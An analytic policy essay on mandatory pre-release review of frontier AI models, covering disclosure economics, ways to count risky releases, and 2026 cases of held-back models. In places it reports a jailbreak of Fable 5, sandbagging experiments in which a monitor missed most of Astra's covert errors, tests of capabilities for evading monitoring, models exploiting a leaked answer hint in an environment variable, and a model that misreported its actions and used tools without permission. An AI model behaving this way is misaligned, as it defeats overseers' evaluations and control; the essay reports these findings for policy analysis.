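This invented example combines reviewers' errors with developers' substitutions. Developers have 20 models ready to release, 5 of them risky. Reviewers refuse 3 of the risky models and, by mistake, 1 of the 15 safe ones. The developers then release 3 variants just outside the rule, 2 of which are risky.

| Stage | Releases | Risky releases | Risky share |
|---|---|---|---|
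| No review | 20 | 5 | 25% |
| After review | 16 | 2 | 12.5% |
| After review and substitution | 19 | 4 | 21% |

The reviewers did fairly well, catching 3 of 5 risky models and stopping only 1 of 15 safe ones. Review reduced the number of risky releases by 1, from 5 to 4, although someone who looked at the reviewers' records alone would credit them with preventing 3. If all 3 variants had been risky, there would have been 5 risky releases, as many as without review, and they would have made up a slightly larger share of all releases (26% rather than 25%).

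Deterrence would lower the number of recorded refusals without changing which models are released. If the developers of 2 of the refused risky models had expected a refusal and never applied, reviewers would have refused 2 models instead of 4, and the same 16 would have reached the market.

The example also treats all risky models as equally dangerous. A variant that stays below a capability threshold is probably less dangerous than the model it replaces. If so, the count understates how much review has reduced the harm. A variant released as open weights could be more dangerous than the original because no one can withdraw it.

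### What silence gives away

Reporting rules work only if somebody reacts to the information. An old economic argument suggests that buyers would react even without a rule. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagined a seller of boxed apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them, and the law forbids lying. They can infer that a seller who promises "at least six" has exactly six, because a seller with seven would have made more money by promising seven. By the same reasoning, a seller who promises nothing has none.

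Any seller with more than the minimum therefore gains by revealing the exact number, and economists say that silence "unravels". *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* (Bar-Gill and Porat, 2017) also cites a 1981 paper by Milgrom for this result. On this argument, a developer that publishes its cyber results but not its biology results should expect readers to assume the worst about biology.

The argument requires that the seller knows the product's quality, that buyers know the seller knows it, and that disclosure is free and easy to verify. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) drops the assumption that every seller is informed. In its model, firms can pay to learn how much harm their product will do, and buyers can't tell whether a silent firm has unfavorable information or none at all.

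Suppose that the harm is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 and that half of all firms have tested. Their equilibrium condition then implies that a firm that has tested publishes any result below about 59 and hides the rest, and that buyers expect a harm of about 59 from any silent firm. Buyers treat a firm that knows its product scores 95 as if it scored about 59, because they may mistake it for one that never tested. If 99% of firms had tested, the cut-off would be about 91. Grossman's full disclosure returns only when every firm has tested and everybody knows it.

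A reporting duty is useful where outsiders don't know which tests a developer has run. It requires the firm whose test result was 95 to disclose it. It also helps firms that have not tested, because buyers stop suspecting them of hiding a result and instead treat them as average, at 50.

In both papers, however, the buyers are the people who suffer if the product is bad. Most customers of a coding model are not the people a cyberattack or biological weapon would hurt, so they may not care what the developer left out. Some may take an alarming test result as evidence that the product is good. In that case, *P* is small or negative, and a report changes the developer's decision only if officials, courts, insurers or worried business customers act on it.

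### Why a duty to disclose can discourage testing

A developer can avoid having to disclose a bad result by not testing. Under voluntary disclosure, the firm in the last example loses nothing by testing except the cost of the test. If the result is 20, it publishes and buyers stop treating it as a 59. If the result is 95, it withholds the result and buyers still treat it as a 59. Under mandatory disclosure, it would have to publish the 95, whereas buyers would have assumed 50 if it had never tested.

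Polinsky and Shavell prove that testing is always worth less to the firm under mandatory disclosure, so fewer firms test. If π(*h*) is the firm's profit when buyers expect harm *h*, the value of a test is then only

E[π(*h*)] − π(E[*h*])

which is the average profit over all possible results, minus the profit at the average result. The difference is positive because an informed firm can adjust its price. When demand is linear, it is exactly half of what the information is worth to society, so firms test too little. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, had earlier put the point as a paradox: a seller will fail to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory.

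Whether less testing is a loss depends on what people would have done with the results. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, found that voluntary disclosure leads sellers to acquire too much information and that mandatory disclosure is the better rule to apply to sellers. Polinsky and Shavell found that either rule can be better, because voluntary disclosure produces more good news that buyers can use but lets sellers conceal bad news.

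Shavell assumed that buyer and seller start with the same information. Bar-Gill and Porat instead consider a homeowner who already suspects that there is water under her house. If she must disclose whatever a surveyor finds, she may prefer not to hire one, because without a survey buyers will confuse her house with better houses that nobody has surveyed. Yet a survey is most useful for a house like hers, since an owner who knew about the water could repair the damage. A developer whose staff have noticed worrying behaviour during training is in much the same position. Bar-Gill and Porat find that voluntary disclosure can be more efficient than mandatory disclosure if the extra investigation leads the seller to invest before the sale. For a developer, that investment would mean building safeguards.

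They also propose a compromise that requires the seller to disclose only after the contract is signed. This discourages investigation less than requiring disclosure before the sale, but more than having no duty to disclose. Confidential reports to officials, such as those that European developers send to the AI Office, may be a similar compromise. The developer loses fewer sales because customers don't see the bad result, but this also means customers can't react to it.

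Heavier penalties for concealment do not reliably reduce it. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) models sellers who owe damages if they withhold an estimate of an asset's value. In the model, raising the damages or the chance of detection makes sellers disclose less often.

If developers can't satisfy a duty to test with a weak test, it stops them from responding to disclosure rules by learning less. Polinsky and Shavell note that a government able to regulate testing perfectly should also require disclosure, because firms could no longer respond this way. But they doubt that regulators know enough to regulate testing that well. For example, American rules require bicycle makers to test their brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers must test for resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but they need not test how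 toxic the smoke is.

A rule that required developers to test whether a model can help with biological weapons would leave similar gaps unless it also specified how hard testers should try to get that help, what tools the model may use, and whether its safeguards are on. If developers choose the tests themselves, the economics paper *Test Design* predicts that simple pass-or-fail certificates will probably dominate, and that a planner could improve matters by raising the standard for a pass. The outside evaluations that Illinois requires give developers less control over the tests, but how much less depends on who picks the evaluator and sets its instructions.

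Officials must also be able to find out whether a developer has results that it hasn't reported. Polinsky and Shavell assume that they can, because the state can issue subpoenas and compel testimony. Even with those powers, officials would find it hard to uncover a suspicion that the developer never formally tested.

Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. In their basic model, this would make the choice between disclosure rules irrelevant. The firm would compensate customers for any harm, so they would have no use for the information, but the firm would still want it to set its price. This result holds only if the firm can pay. A developer that expects to go bankrupt after a catastrophe has no reason to count losses beyond what it owns, so it sets *L* too low in its calculation.

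### Should review be mandatory?

The public argument over mandatory review depends on the same quantities. Castro wrote *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, while the White House was still considering what became the June order. He rejects the comparison with medicines, arguing that AI models are information products, closer to software or publishing, and that the American tradition is to punish unlawful speech afterwards instead of requiring permission beforehand. Relying on liability after the event is reasonable for harm that a court can put right, but much less reasonable for the catastrophic harm that concerns supporters of review.

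Castro's main practical objection is delay. He argues that developers produce new models in months, whereas the Federal Aviation Administration takes five to nine years to review the safety of a new aircraft. Sexton, who makes Third Way's case for mandatory vetting, accepts that agencies can take years and that this is a real drawback. He wants decisions to block a model to be time-bound and reversible, and he wants defenders of critical infrastructure to get new models first. He would also raise CAISI's budget from $15 million to at least $100 million a year. A 30-day review would add far less to *D* than a five-year one, so much of this disagreement is about whether a properly funded agency would meet its deadlines.

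Castro and Sexton both fear political interference. Castro warned that Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War would have looked very different if the government could easily have held up all the company's commercial releases. Officials then suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June without any pre-approval law. The suspension supports his fear but weakens his case against such a law, because officials were able to act without one. Sexton concludes that a statute should replace this improvised power with a predictable one, noting that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which he considers similar in capability to Fable 5, received very different treatment. But he concedes that a future administration could misuse an agency's authority over releases.

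One way to limit this is to give the work to government-licensed private auditors, known as independent verification organisations. Under the FRONTIER Act, which two members of the House introduced in July 2026, an auditor would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce about an imminent catastrophic risk, and the Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model. Sexton notes that the final decision would still be political and that, because the companies would pay their own auditors, a badly designed scheme could lead the auditors to approve models without proper scrutiny.

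On safety, Castro argues that restricting American companies would not keep dangerous capabilities from determined attackers, because other countries will keep producing frontier models and anyone can download open-weight models released abroad. He assumes that these substitutes are about as capable as the American models and arrive soon. This is in some tension with his concern for American leadership. The United States has a large lead to lose only if its models are well ahead, and in that case blocking a release would keep some capabilities from attackers until others catch up. His alternative is to fix the insecure software that attackers exploit, but that takes time, and delaying a release would allow more time for it.

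Sexton's argument depends on reviewers being able to tell a risky model from a safe one, quickly and more reliably than the developer's own staff. He admits that calling a model safe is "an assessment, not a scientific fact", and the regulator that Carpenter and Ting describe makes both wrong approvals and wrong rejections even when it sees every test result. Sexton also has to assume that developers do not move the risk elsewhere. His memo would cover any laboratory that wants to release a frontier model in the United States, including foreign companies that sell there, but not weights that someone posts on a server abroad.

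In the 20-model example, Castro is right that refusing the three risky models does not improve safety if the same developers or others later release equally dangerous versions of all three. Sexton's argument holds only if at least one of the three has no such later release, or if its release is delayed long enough for defenders to prepare. That gain must also be worth losing one safe model and delaying the other 16 while they await approval.

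## How can risky releases be counted?

The example of 20 candidate models relied on knowing which 5 were risky. Nobody has a list of which real models are risky. To make one, researchers would need a measure of risk that is consistent across developers and years, and they would have to decide what counts as one release.

### Measures of a model's risk

Training compute, the count of operations that Europe and California use to decide which models their rules cover, is the easiest measure to state. It describes what went into a model and only indirectly what the model can do. The developer does the counting and can stay under a threshold by training a smaller model on a larger one's answers. Better training methods also give the same capability for less computing, so a fixed threshold misses a growing number of capable models. Compute doesn't reflect safeguards either. According to Anthropic's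 *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 share their weights, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did, so they have the same training compute despite their different safeguards.

General capability scores measure results instead. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines a model's scores on many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one number. Epoch controls the method, so developers can't set their own scores, but they can train models towards the benchmarks. Scores also become less informative as models approach the maximum score on older tests or test questions leak into training data.

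A more basic problem is that a general score mixes dangerous abilities with harmless ones. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6 Sol, on software vulnerabilities that became public only in the summer of 2026. Astra built working exploits for 31.5% of them and Sol for 5.5%. But Sol was very slightly better at predicting which altered shells of a virus used in gene therapy would package properly. A single score would not show that the gap is wide in cybersecurity and absent on this test of biological design.

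Developers' own risk levels are more specific. In biology, OpenAI rates a model "High" if it can give novices meaningful help to create a known severe threat, and "Critical" if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one or can complete the whole engineering cycle without a human. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale operations, and Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems on its own. Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 levels cover only chemical and biological weapons. A CB-1 model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and a CB-2 model could replace the rare expert talent needed to develop a novel one.

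High and CB-1 are close, but the upper levels don't match. A researcher who recorded only whether a model had reached its developer's top level would count Astra and leave out Fable 5.1. The developer also writes the definitions, runs most of the tests and makes the decision. OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, based on expert assessments and results from the previous few days. It confirmed the level in September.

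Some of these decisions reflect caution more than measured capability. OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology because the model exceeded the thresholds on three of four tests, but it suspects that two of the four are saturated, meaning that models now score too high for the tests to distinguish between them. Early in 2026, Anthropic decided to write sabotage risk reports for every frontier model more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so that compliance would not depend on what it called "difficult and subjective" assessments of capability.

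Developers can also change the levels. The commentator thezvi writes in *Claude Opus 4.8* that Anthropic used to ask whether a model could significantly help people seeking novel weapons, and now asks only whether it can substitute for scarce, world-leading expertise. He calls this a strictly harder threshold to reach, and objects that Anthropic described the change as a clarification in the model's system card but as a revision in its own policy. A chart of the same models would now show fewer of them reaching the threshold. Developers can also raise their risk ratings. With Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

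The problem extends well beyond two companies. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 developers' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Thresholds often depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition. The scoring involved judgement and covered what companies wrote, not what they did. But a researcher applying a framework to somebody else's model has only the written version to work from.

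Even if the definition stays the same, the tests it depends on can stop being informative. OpenAI has retired both of the benchmarks it used to identify High capability in cybersecurity, because newer models had saturated them. It is also retiring a protein-binding test in which the model had to pick working designs from groups of five. Some intermediate versions of the model had found an environment variable containing the phrase "single_true" and inferred that each group had exactly one right answer. Astra scored 100% on a public exploit benchmark, but OpenAI thinks contamination may have inflated the score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different published flaw from memory.

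A model could in principle deliberately lower its own score, which researchers call sandbagging. Astra's accuracy on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge fell from 84.8% to 68.9% when OpenAI told it to underperform. When the instructions also said to avoid detection, a monitor reading the models' written reasoning caught nearly all of the deliberate errors by the older GPT-5.6 Sol but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch a model that sandbagged covertly. These experiments show that Astra can sandbag when told to, but not that it has ever done so on a real evaluation.

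When the UK AI Security Institute tests a model, the institute chooses the questions instead of the developer. It tested Astra for abilities that could help a model escape monitoring. It estimated that, without writing out any reasoning, Astra could solve half of competition mathematics problems that correspond to 30.9 minutes of work, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also followed instructions about the form of its written reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol. The institute concluded that Astra had capabilities that could let it evade monitoring, but it did not test whether Astra actually succeeds.

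The institute still depends on the developer for access and time. It could not complete its tests of Astra working as an agent, and it warned that the 30.9-minute figure might be inflated because the model had seen some of the problems before. Such results are hard to turn into a yearly series because testers reasonably ask new questions as models change.

The most useful evidence for counting risky releases comes from outside testers who give successive models the same tasks. Irregular, a private security laboratory, did this with 226 challenges based on real software and hardware. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 and Astra solved 86, but neither solved any of the 7 hardest. A count could list the level each developer assigned to its model beside results like these, with the date and the wording of the threshold that applied.

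### Capability before safeguards, risk after them

Whether a release is risky depends on both the model's capability and its safeguards, so each release needs two entries, one for each. Stelling and colleagues describe an "if-then" relationship between the two, in which if an indicator of risk reaches its threshold, an indicator of how well the safeguards work must reach a threshold too.

Combining the two entries gives misleading results. On ordinary access, Astra completed 2.4% of OpenAI's tasks in creating proof-of-concept exploits and GPT-5.6 Sol completed 5%, so Astra, the newer model, looks weaker. Under Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders, Astra completed 92% and Sol 90%, which shows that refusals had hidden almost all of the capability. The way refusals are scored can also move a model across a threshold. On a test of hands-on biological knowledge, Astra answered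 63% of questions correctly, below the expert baseline of 80%. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, to get a cautious upper bound, the score was 90%, above the baseline.

The second entry can also change while the first stays the same. Somebody may discover a jailbreak a month after launch, or the developer may loosen a filter. If a rule led developers to build much better safeguards, a measure of capability alone would show no effect.

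The system cards for Astra and for Anthropic's 5.1 model contain enough to attempt a classification.

| Release | Capability before safeguards | Evidence on safeguards | Risky? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, ordinary access | Critical in cyber, High in biology | Four private testing firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria; an outside biosecurity group found that it refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse | No, by OpenAI's standard |
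| Astra, Daybreak Blue | The same | Completes 92% of exploit-creation tasks; relies on vetting, account security and monitoring | Depends on the vetting |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | CB-1; strongest cyber results of any Anthropic release, with Mythos 5.1 | Classifiers block high-risk work; Anthropic found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak | No, by Anthropic's standard |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | The same | More permissive safeguards; access only for vetted people and organisations | Depends on the vetting |

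A researcher who counted releases by dangerous capability would count all four as risky. If the developers' standards are right, the count after safeguards is between zero and two. Those standards are lenient in places. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, found that about one in six of the biology requests it thought Astra should refuse got through. OpenAI in effect replies that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help, so one answer that gets past one layer of safeguards matters less. OpenAI's own automated searches also found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and the company then worked to block them. A researcher who treated any such bypass as a failure of the safeguards would classify ordinary Astra as risky.

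Completion rates measure what an approved user can do, so they don't test vetting, which is a different kind of safeguard. With vetting, the risk depends on how often a dishonest applicant gets approved or an attacker takes over an approved account.

Releases with missing evidence need their own category. Ziosi and colleagues note that developers have adopted model and system cards unevenly. If researchers treated every model without a published card as untested, a reporting rule would appear to reduce risky releases as soon as it took effect, because developers would publish tests they were already running. Researchers should therefore separate "tested but unpublished" from "untested" wherever the difference can be established. They should also keep dated copies of the cards, since OpenAI changed Astra's several times in its first month, once to correct health scores from a misconfigured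 test.

### What is one release?

The same two system cards show how much the count depends on the unit. OpenAI's card first covered only Astra. By the end of September 2026, the company had added GPT-6 Sol, the smaller GPT-6 Luna, and dots, a set of always-on agents that run on Astra. Anthropic's card covers Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and Mythos 5.1 also powers the product Claude Security. That makes two model families, or four sets of weights. Counting each product and access level separately gives at least ten releases, because Sol and Luna are also available through Daybreak Blue with fewer refusals.

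Counting model families would be too coarse. OpenAI judged Astra to be Critical in cybersecurity but Sol and Luna, from the same family, only High, and a single entry would give all three the same classification. Version names are finer, but developers choose them, so a company could try to avoid a rule on "new models" by calling its next one an update. Counting only models that advance the frontier would leave out too much, because a model can be dangerous without being the most capable one available. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, for example, describes it as not more capable overall than the earlier Fable 5, so this count would exclude it.

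Who has access to a model also matters. A count of public launches would omit Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected defenders. If Anthropic had later made the same model available to everyone, a count of new models would have missed that second release, even though it would have been more dangerous than the first.

One workable rule is to count a release when a set of weights first reaches anyone outside the developer, and to log separately every later change that widens access or weakens safeguards. Major retraining produces new weights, so it counts as a new release whatever the developer calls it. By this rule, the two system cards cover four releases, and Daybreak Blue, dots and Claude Security go in the log. When Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the June suspension, that would also have been a log entry rather than two new releases.

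A weakness of this unit is that developers change weights often, and some changes are trivial. Researchers would have to set a minimum size for an update to count, preferably before they see the data, because a lower minimum adds mostly minor updates to the total and can make the risky share look smaller.

### Volume and composition

Once each release has a classification, the number of risky releases *R* is the number of releases *N* times the risky share *s*:

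*R* = *N* × *s*

A rule can reduce *R* by reducing the number of releases, which is a volume effect, or by changing the mix, which is a composition effect. The change in *R* splits exactly into the two:

change in *R* = (average *s* × change in *N*) + (average *N* × change in *s*)

Each average is the midpoint of the values before and after. In the 20-model example, review alone reduced total releases from 20 to 16 and risky releases from 5 to 2. The risky share fell from 0.25 to 0.125, an average of 0.1875, so the volume effect of 4 fewer releases is 0.1875 × −4 = −0.75. The average number of releases was 18, so the composition effect is 18 × −0.125 = −2.25. The two effects add up to −3, the total change in risky releases.

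The calculation uses averages because both quantities change at once. With the starting values alone, the two effects would be −1 and −2.5, and their total of −3.5 would overstate the drop by half a release.

| From 20 releases, 5 of them risky, to: | Volume | Composition | Change in risky releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 releases, 2 risky (review alone) | −0.75 | −2.25 | −3 |
| 19 releases, 4 risky (after substitution) | −0.23 | −0.77 | −1 |
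| 15 releases, 5 risky (only safe models withdrawn) | −1.46 | +1.46 | 0 |

In the last row, a rule has driven five safe models off the market and left every risky one. The number of risky releases is unchanged because the larger share of risky models among those that remain exactly offsets the volume effect.

The split shows what changed but not why. The numbers are also so small that reclassifying one safe model in the second row as risky would erase the whole improvement. The dispute over Astra's biology refusals shows how easily such a reclassification could happen.

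### When capability rises

The calculation so far compares releases with and without a rule in the same year. Comparing different years raises another problem, because newer models may be capable enough to be dangerous when earlier ones were not. On OpenAI's test of breaking out of restricted software environments, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded against 1 of 22 targets and its successor, Astra, succeeded against 10.

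Suppose that developers release 20 models in the year before a rule takes effect, 5 of them risky. Capability then rises, so that 10 of the next year's 20 models would be risky without the rule. With the rule, developers release 18 models, 7 of them risky. The number of risky releases has risen by 2 from the previous year, and the decomposition attributes −0.64 of the change to volume and +2.64 to composition. But the rule prevented 3 risky releases. Compared with the same year without the rule, volume contributed −0.89 and composition −2.11.

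If the danger threshold rose every year to keep pace with the frontier, the count might stay level while the models became more dangerous. Stelling and colleagues see a similar problem in frameworks that measure risk relative to competitors, because the whole industry's standards could weaken together. A fixed threshold could instead overcount risky releases, because a capability that was dangerous in 2026 may do less harm after defenders have repaired the software it could attack.

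The relevant comparison is therefore with the number of risky releases that developers would have made in the same year without the rule (the counterfactual). Nobody can observe that number, so researchers have to estimate it, for example from developers or models that the rule doesn't cover.

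## Which models have been held back, and by whom?

At least seven times in 2026, the US government or a developer delayed, restricted or cancelled the release of a frontier model. The government ordered one of these interventions and requested another. Anthropic and OpenAI decided on the other five themselves, including the only cancellation. This count separates government and company decisions too neatly, because officials and companies were often in talks at the time and sometimes had the same worries.

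### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic says that in the weeks before Fable 5 launched on 9 June, it worked with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private firms to attack the model's safeguards, for thousands of hours in total. It had also moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on cyber safeguards, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

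Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Anthropic's Fable 5 so that it identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report and ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for foreign nationals, including its own employees. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, in a letter that did not explain the security concern in detail. Because the company could not check its users' nationality in real time, it switched both models off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

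Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted requests to take Fable 5 off the market voluntarily. The requests presumably came before the order, since the model was no longer on the market afterwards. If so, this is better evidence for Conner's "implicit threat" than the order alone, because the company refused a request and was soon given an order. However, the request concerned a model already on sale, and officials might treat a developer that declined a review before launch differently.

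Anthropic complied but disputed the facts. It had received only verbal evidence of the bypass, which it said consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company later tested other models on the one exploit in Amazon's report, and all of them reproduced it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest models. Anthropic also argued that such a standard would halt nearly every frontier release, because every safeguard in the industry has some narrow bypass.

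Anthropic's classifiers block clearly harmful requests, such as building a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as looking for vulnerabilities. They also block some requests that are probably innocent, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. Anthropic made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A jailbreak that only unblocks requests in the margin produces answers that would probably have been safe to give anyway, and Anthropic says the Amazon technique is this kind of jailbreak.

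Even so, the company trained a new classifier with the government's help. It blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and CyberScoop expected it to make defensive security work with Fable 5 harder. Anthropic reports that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that judgment applied to the old safeguards, the government's testers thought the model was already well protected before the new classifier was added.

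Access returned in stages, starting on 26 June, when the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* dates the end of the controls to 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that, under the Commerce Department's conditions, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. In the letter setting out these conditions, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned that the department could reimpose the controls.

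Anthropic promised more than those conditions required. It offered the government expanded early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, and said it would assign technical staff and computing power to help with the testing. The order's main lasting effect may therefore be on Anthropic's later models. It kept Fable 5 itself off the market for just under three weeks and led Anthropic to add one more classifier.

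Anthropic also began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much capability a technique adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily an attacker could find out about it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two. It might score higher on ease if a plain request to fix some code was enough. The definition of a risky release needs a stated threshold for "inadequate", and a scale like this could supply one. But the companies drafting it would be grading models they build or sell.

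The government has not published its evidence, so outsiders have mostly Anthropic's side. If Anthropic is right, the release was not risky, and the order interrupted it while barely changing the risk. The order looks more useful if officials knew of a more serious bypass, but nothing in Lutnick's published conditions points to one.

### The request to limit GPT-5.6

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reported, citing a source familiar with the matter, that the White House Offices of the National Cyber Director and of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI before the launch of GPT-5.6 to limit initial access to government-approved partners. Axios called this the first pre-emptive request of its kind to an American AI company. The source said the government intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

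On 26 June, OpenAI opened the three GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna, to what it called a small group of trusted partners. The Stack cites a Bloomberg report that 20 partners received access through Amazon's cloud service. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI shared customers' names with the government, which gave feedback. It says customers had to be "cleared", whereas OpenAI's announcement says only that the company had told the government who was taking part.

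In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said it did not want this process to become the long-term default, because the process kept the best tools from users, developers and cyber defenders. OpenAI had agreed to it because it thought this was the best way to reach a broad release within weeks. Sol fell short of the Critical threshold in OpenAI's own framework. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and some of the building blocks of an exploit, but did not produce a complete working exploit by itself.

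The general release followed on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the company made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration. The article does not list the changes, so it is unclear how many concerned safeguards. Most of the safeguards OpenAI has described were in place by the start of the preview, including classifiers that could pause an answer while a larger model reviewed the conversation. By then, the company had also used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks.

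How much of the delay the government caused is uncertain. In its announcement, OpenAI attributes the limited preview to the government's request, but it also says that a phased release was its own response to uncertainty about what the model could do. Human testers were to keep attacking the safeguards for two more weeks, about as long as the preview lasted. Altman had told staff beforehand that he hoped for a general release a "couple of weeks later". Without the request, OpenAI might have released the model to everyone on 26 June, or it might have run a shorter or larger preview of its own.

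According to Axios' source, OpenAI was already working with the administration on this release before Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline, so the June order against Anthropic did not start that cooperation either. The order may still have influenced the terms, because OpenAI's decision to accept a list of approved customers became public only afterward.

The White House denied having given the "green light" that Axios reported on 7 July, but some press accounts, including Quartz (2026), continued to describe an approval. Before the preview, Lutnick had reportedly wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of the government had "tested and approved" the model. Because that phrase comes from an unnamed source, it doesn't disprove the denial, but it suggests that at least one senior official saw the process as approval and that OpenAI had reason to see it that way too.

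### Did the government's testers influence the decisions?

*Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from the AI policy publication Transformer, describes the government's testers at CAISI as peripheral to both cases. The Commerce Department formally made the decision on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but according to Transformer it emerged from a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including former AI adviser David Sacks, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. CAISI seems to have tested the model only days before it went offline, and its director, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on the model's capabilities. The evaluations seem to have had little effect on what followed, though a review that stops risky models presumably has to act on what its testers find.

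Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday, but Transformer credits Bessent and Wiles with pushing the Commerce Department to work with the company on restoring access. It also reports that the administration removed CAISI's new head in April, four days into his tenure, and in June stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments. The halt on publication is one reason outsiders cannot check Anthropic's claim that Fable 5's safeguards impressed CAISI.

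Transformer is more persuasive on Anthropic's case than on OpenAI's. It names the people involved in Anthropic's case and draws on earlier reporting by Politico. It gives much less detail on GPT-5.6, and Axios reported that CAISI did the additional testing while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. Transformer's and Axios's accounts are compatible if CAISI ran the tests and other people made the decision. Transformer also notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's system cards list several vulnerabilities found by the UK's institute and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have reported flaws privately, but it also has about a sixth of the UK institute's funding.

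If test results had little to do with either decision, neither case shows how well a technical review would separate risky models from safe ones. The two cases are better evidence of how developers behave when they can't predict what officials will accept. Anthropic and OpenAI each negotiated, added or changed something, and released their model to the public within three weeks. Neither gave up its model, as developers of some borderline products would under Henry and Ottaviani's theory.

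### Models that developers held back themselves

Developers were holding back models long before governments asked them to. In 2019, OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2 because it feared that people would use it to produce deceptive text. It released the model in stages and made the full version available to download nine months later.

Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos Preview lasted about half as long, but the public never received that model. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports Amodei's account that Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February but did not make them generally available until June, when stronger cyber safeguards were ready. The public then received Fable 5, a later model. Amodei counts this as a four-month delay. If each set of weights is a separate release, though, Anthropic released Mythos Preview on restricted terms and then released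 Fable 5, a different model.

Amodei wrote that the decision "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The estimate may be generous, because he was listing decisions that reflected well on his company in reply to a critic, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. His claim that Anthropic was ahead is more plausible than his estimate of how much of the lead it gave up. In October, the company said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at cyber exploits. That was about eight months after Anthropic first had a model of that class. Access was restricted for four of those months, which gave defenders a head start.

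OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra and restricted its release terms, and attributed both decisions to its own Preparedness Framework. But it had also submitted Astra to the confidential federal review, so outsiders can't tell whether officials influenced the terms.

Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported in the Wall Street Journal on 28 September that OpenAI had abandoned plans to launch its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in ChatGPT and Codex in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes giving users a false account of what it had or hadn't done, and more likely to act without permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe. OpenAI would work on the safety of later models instead.

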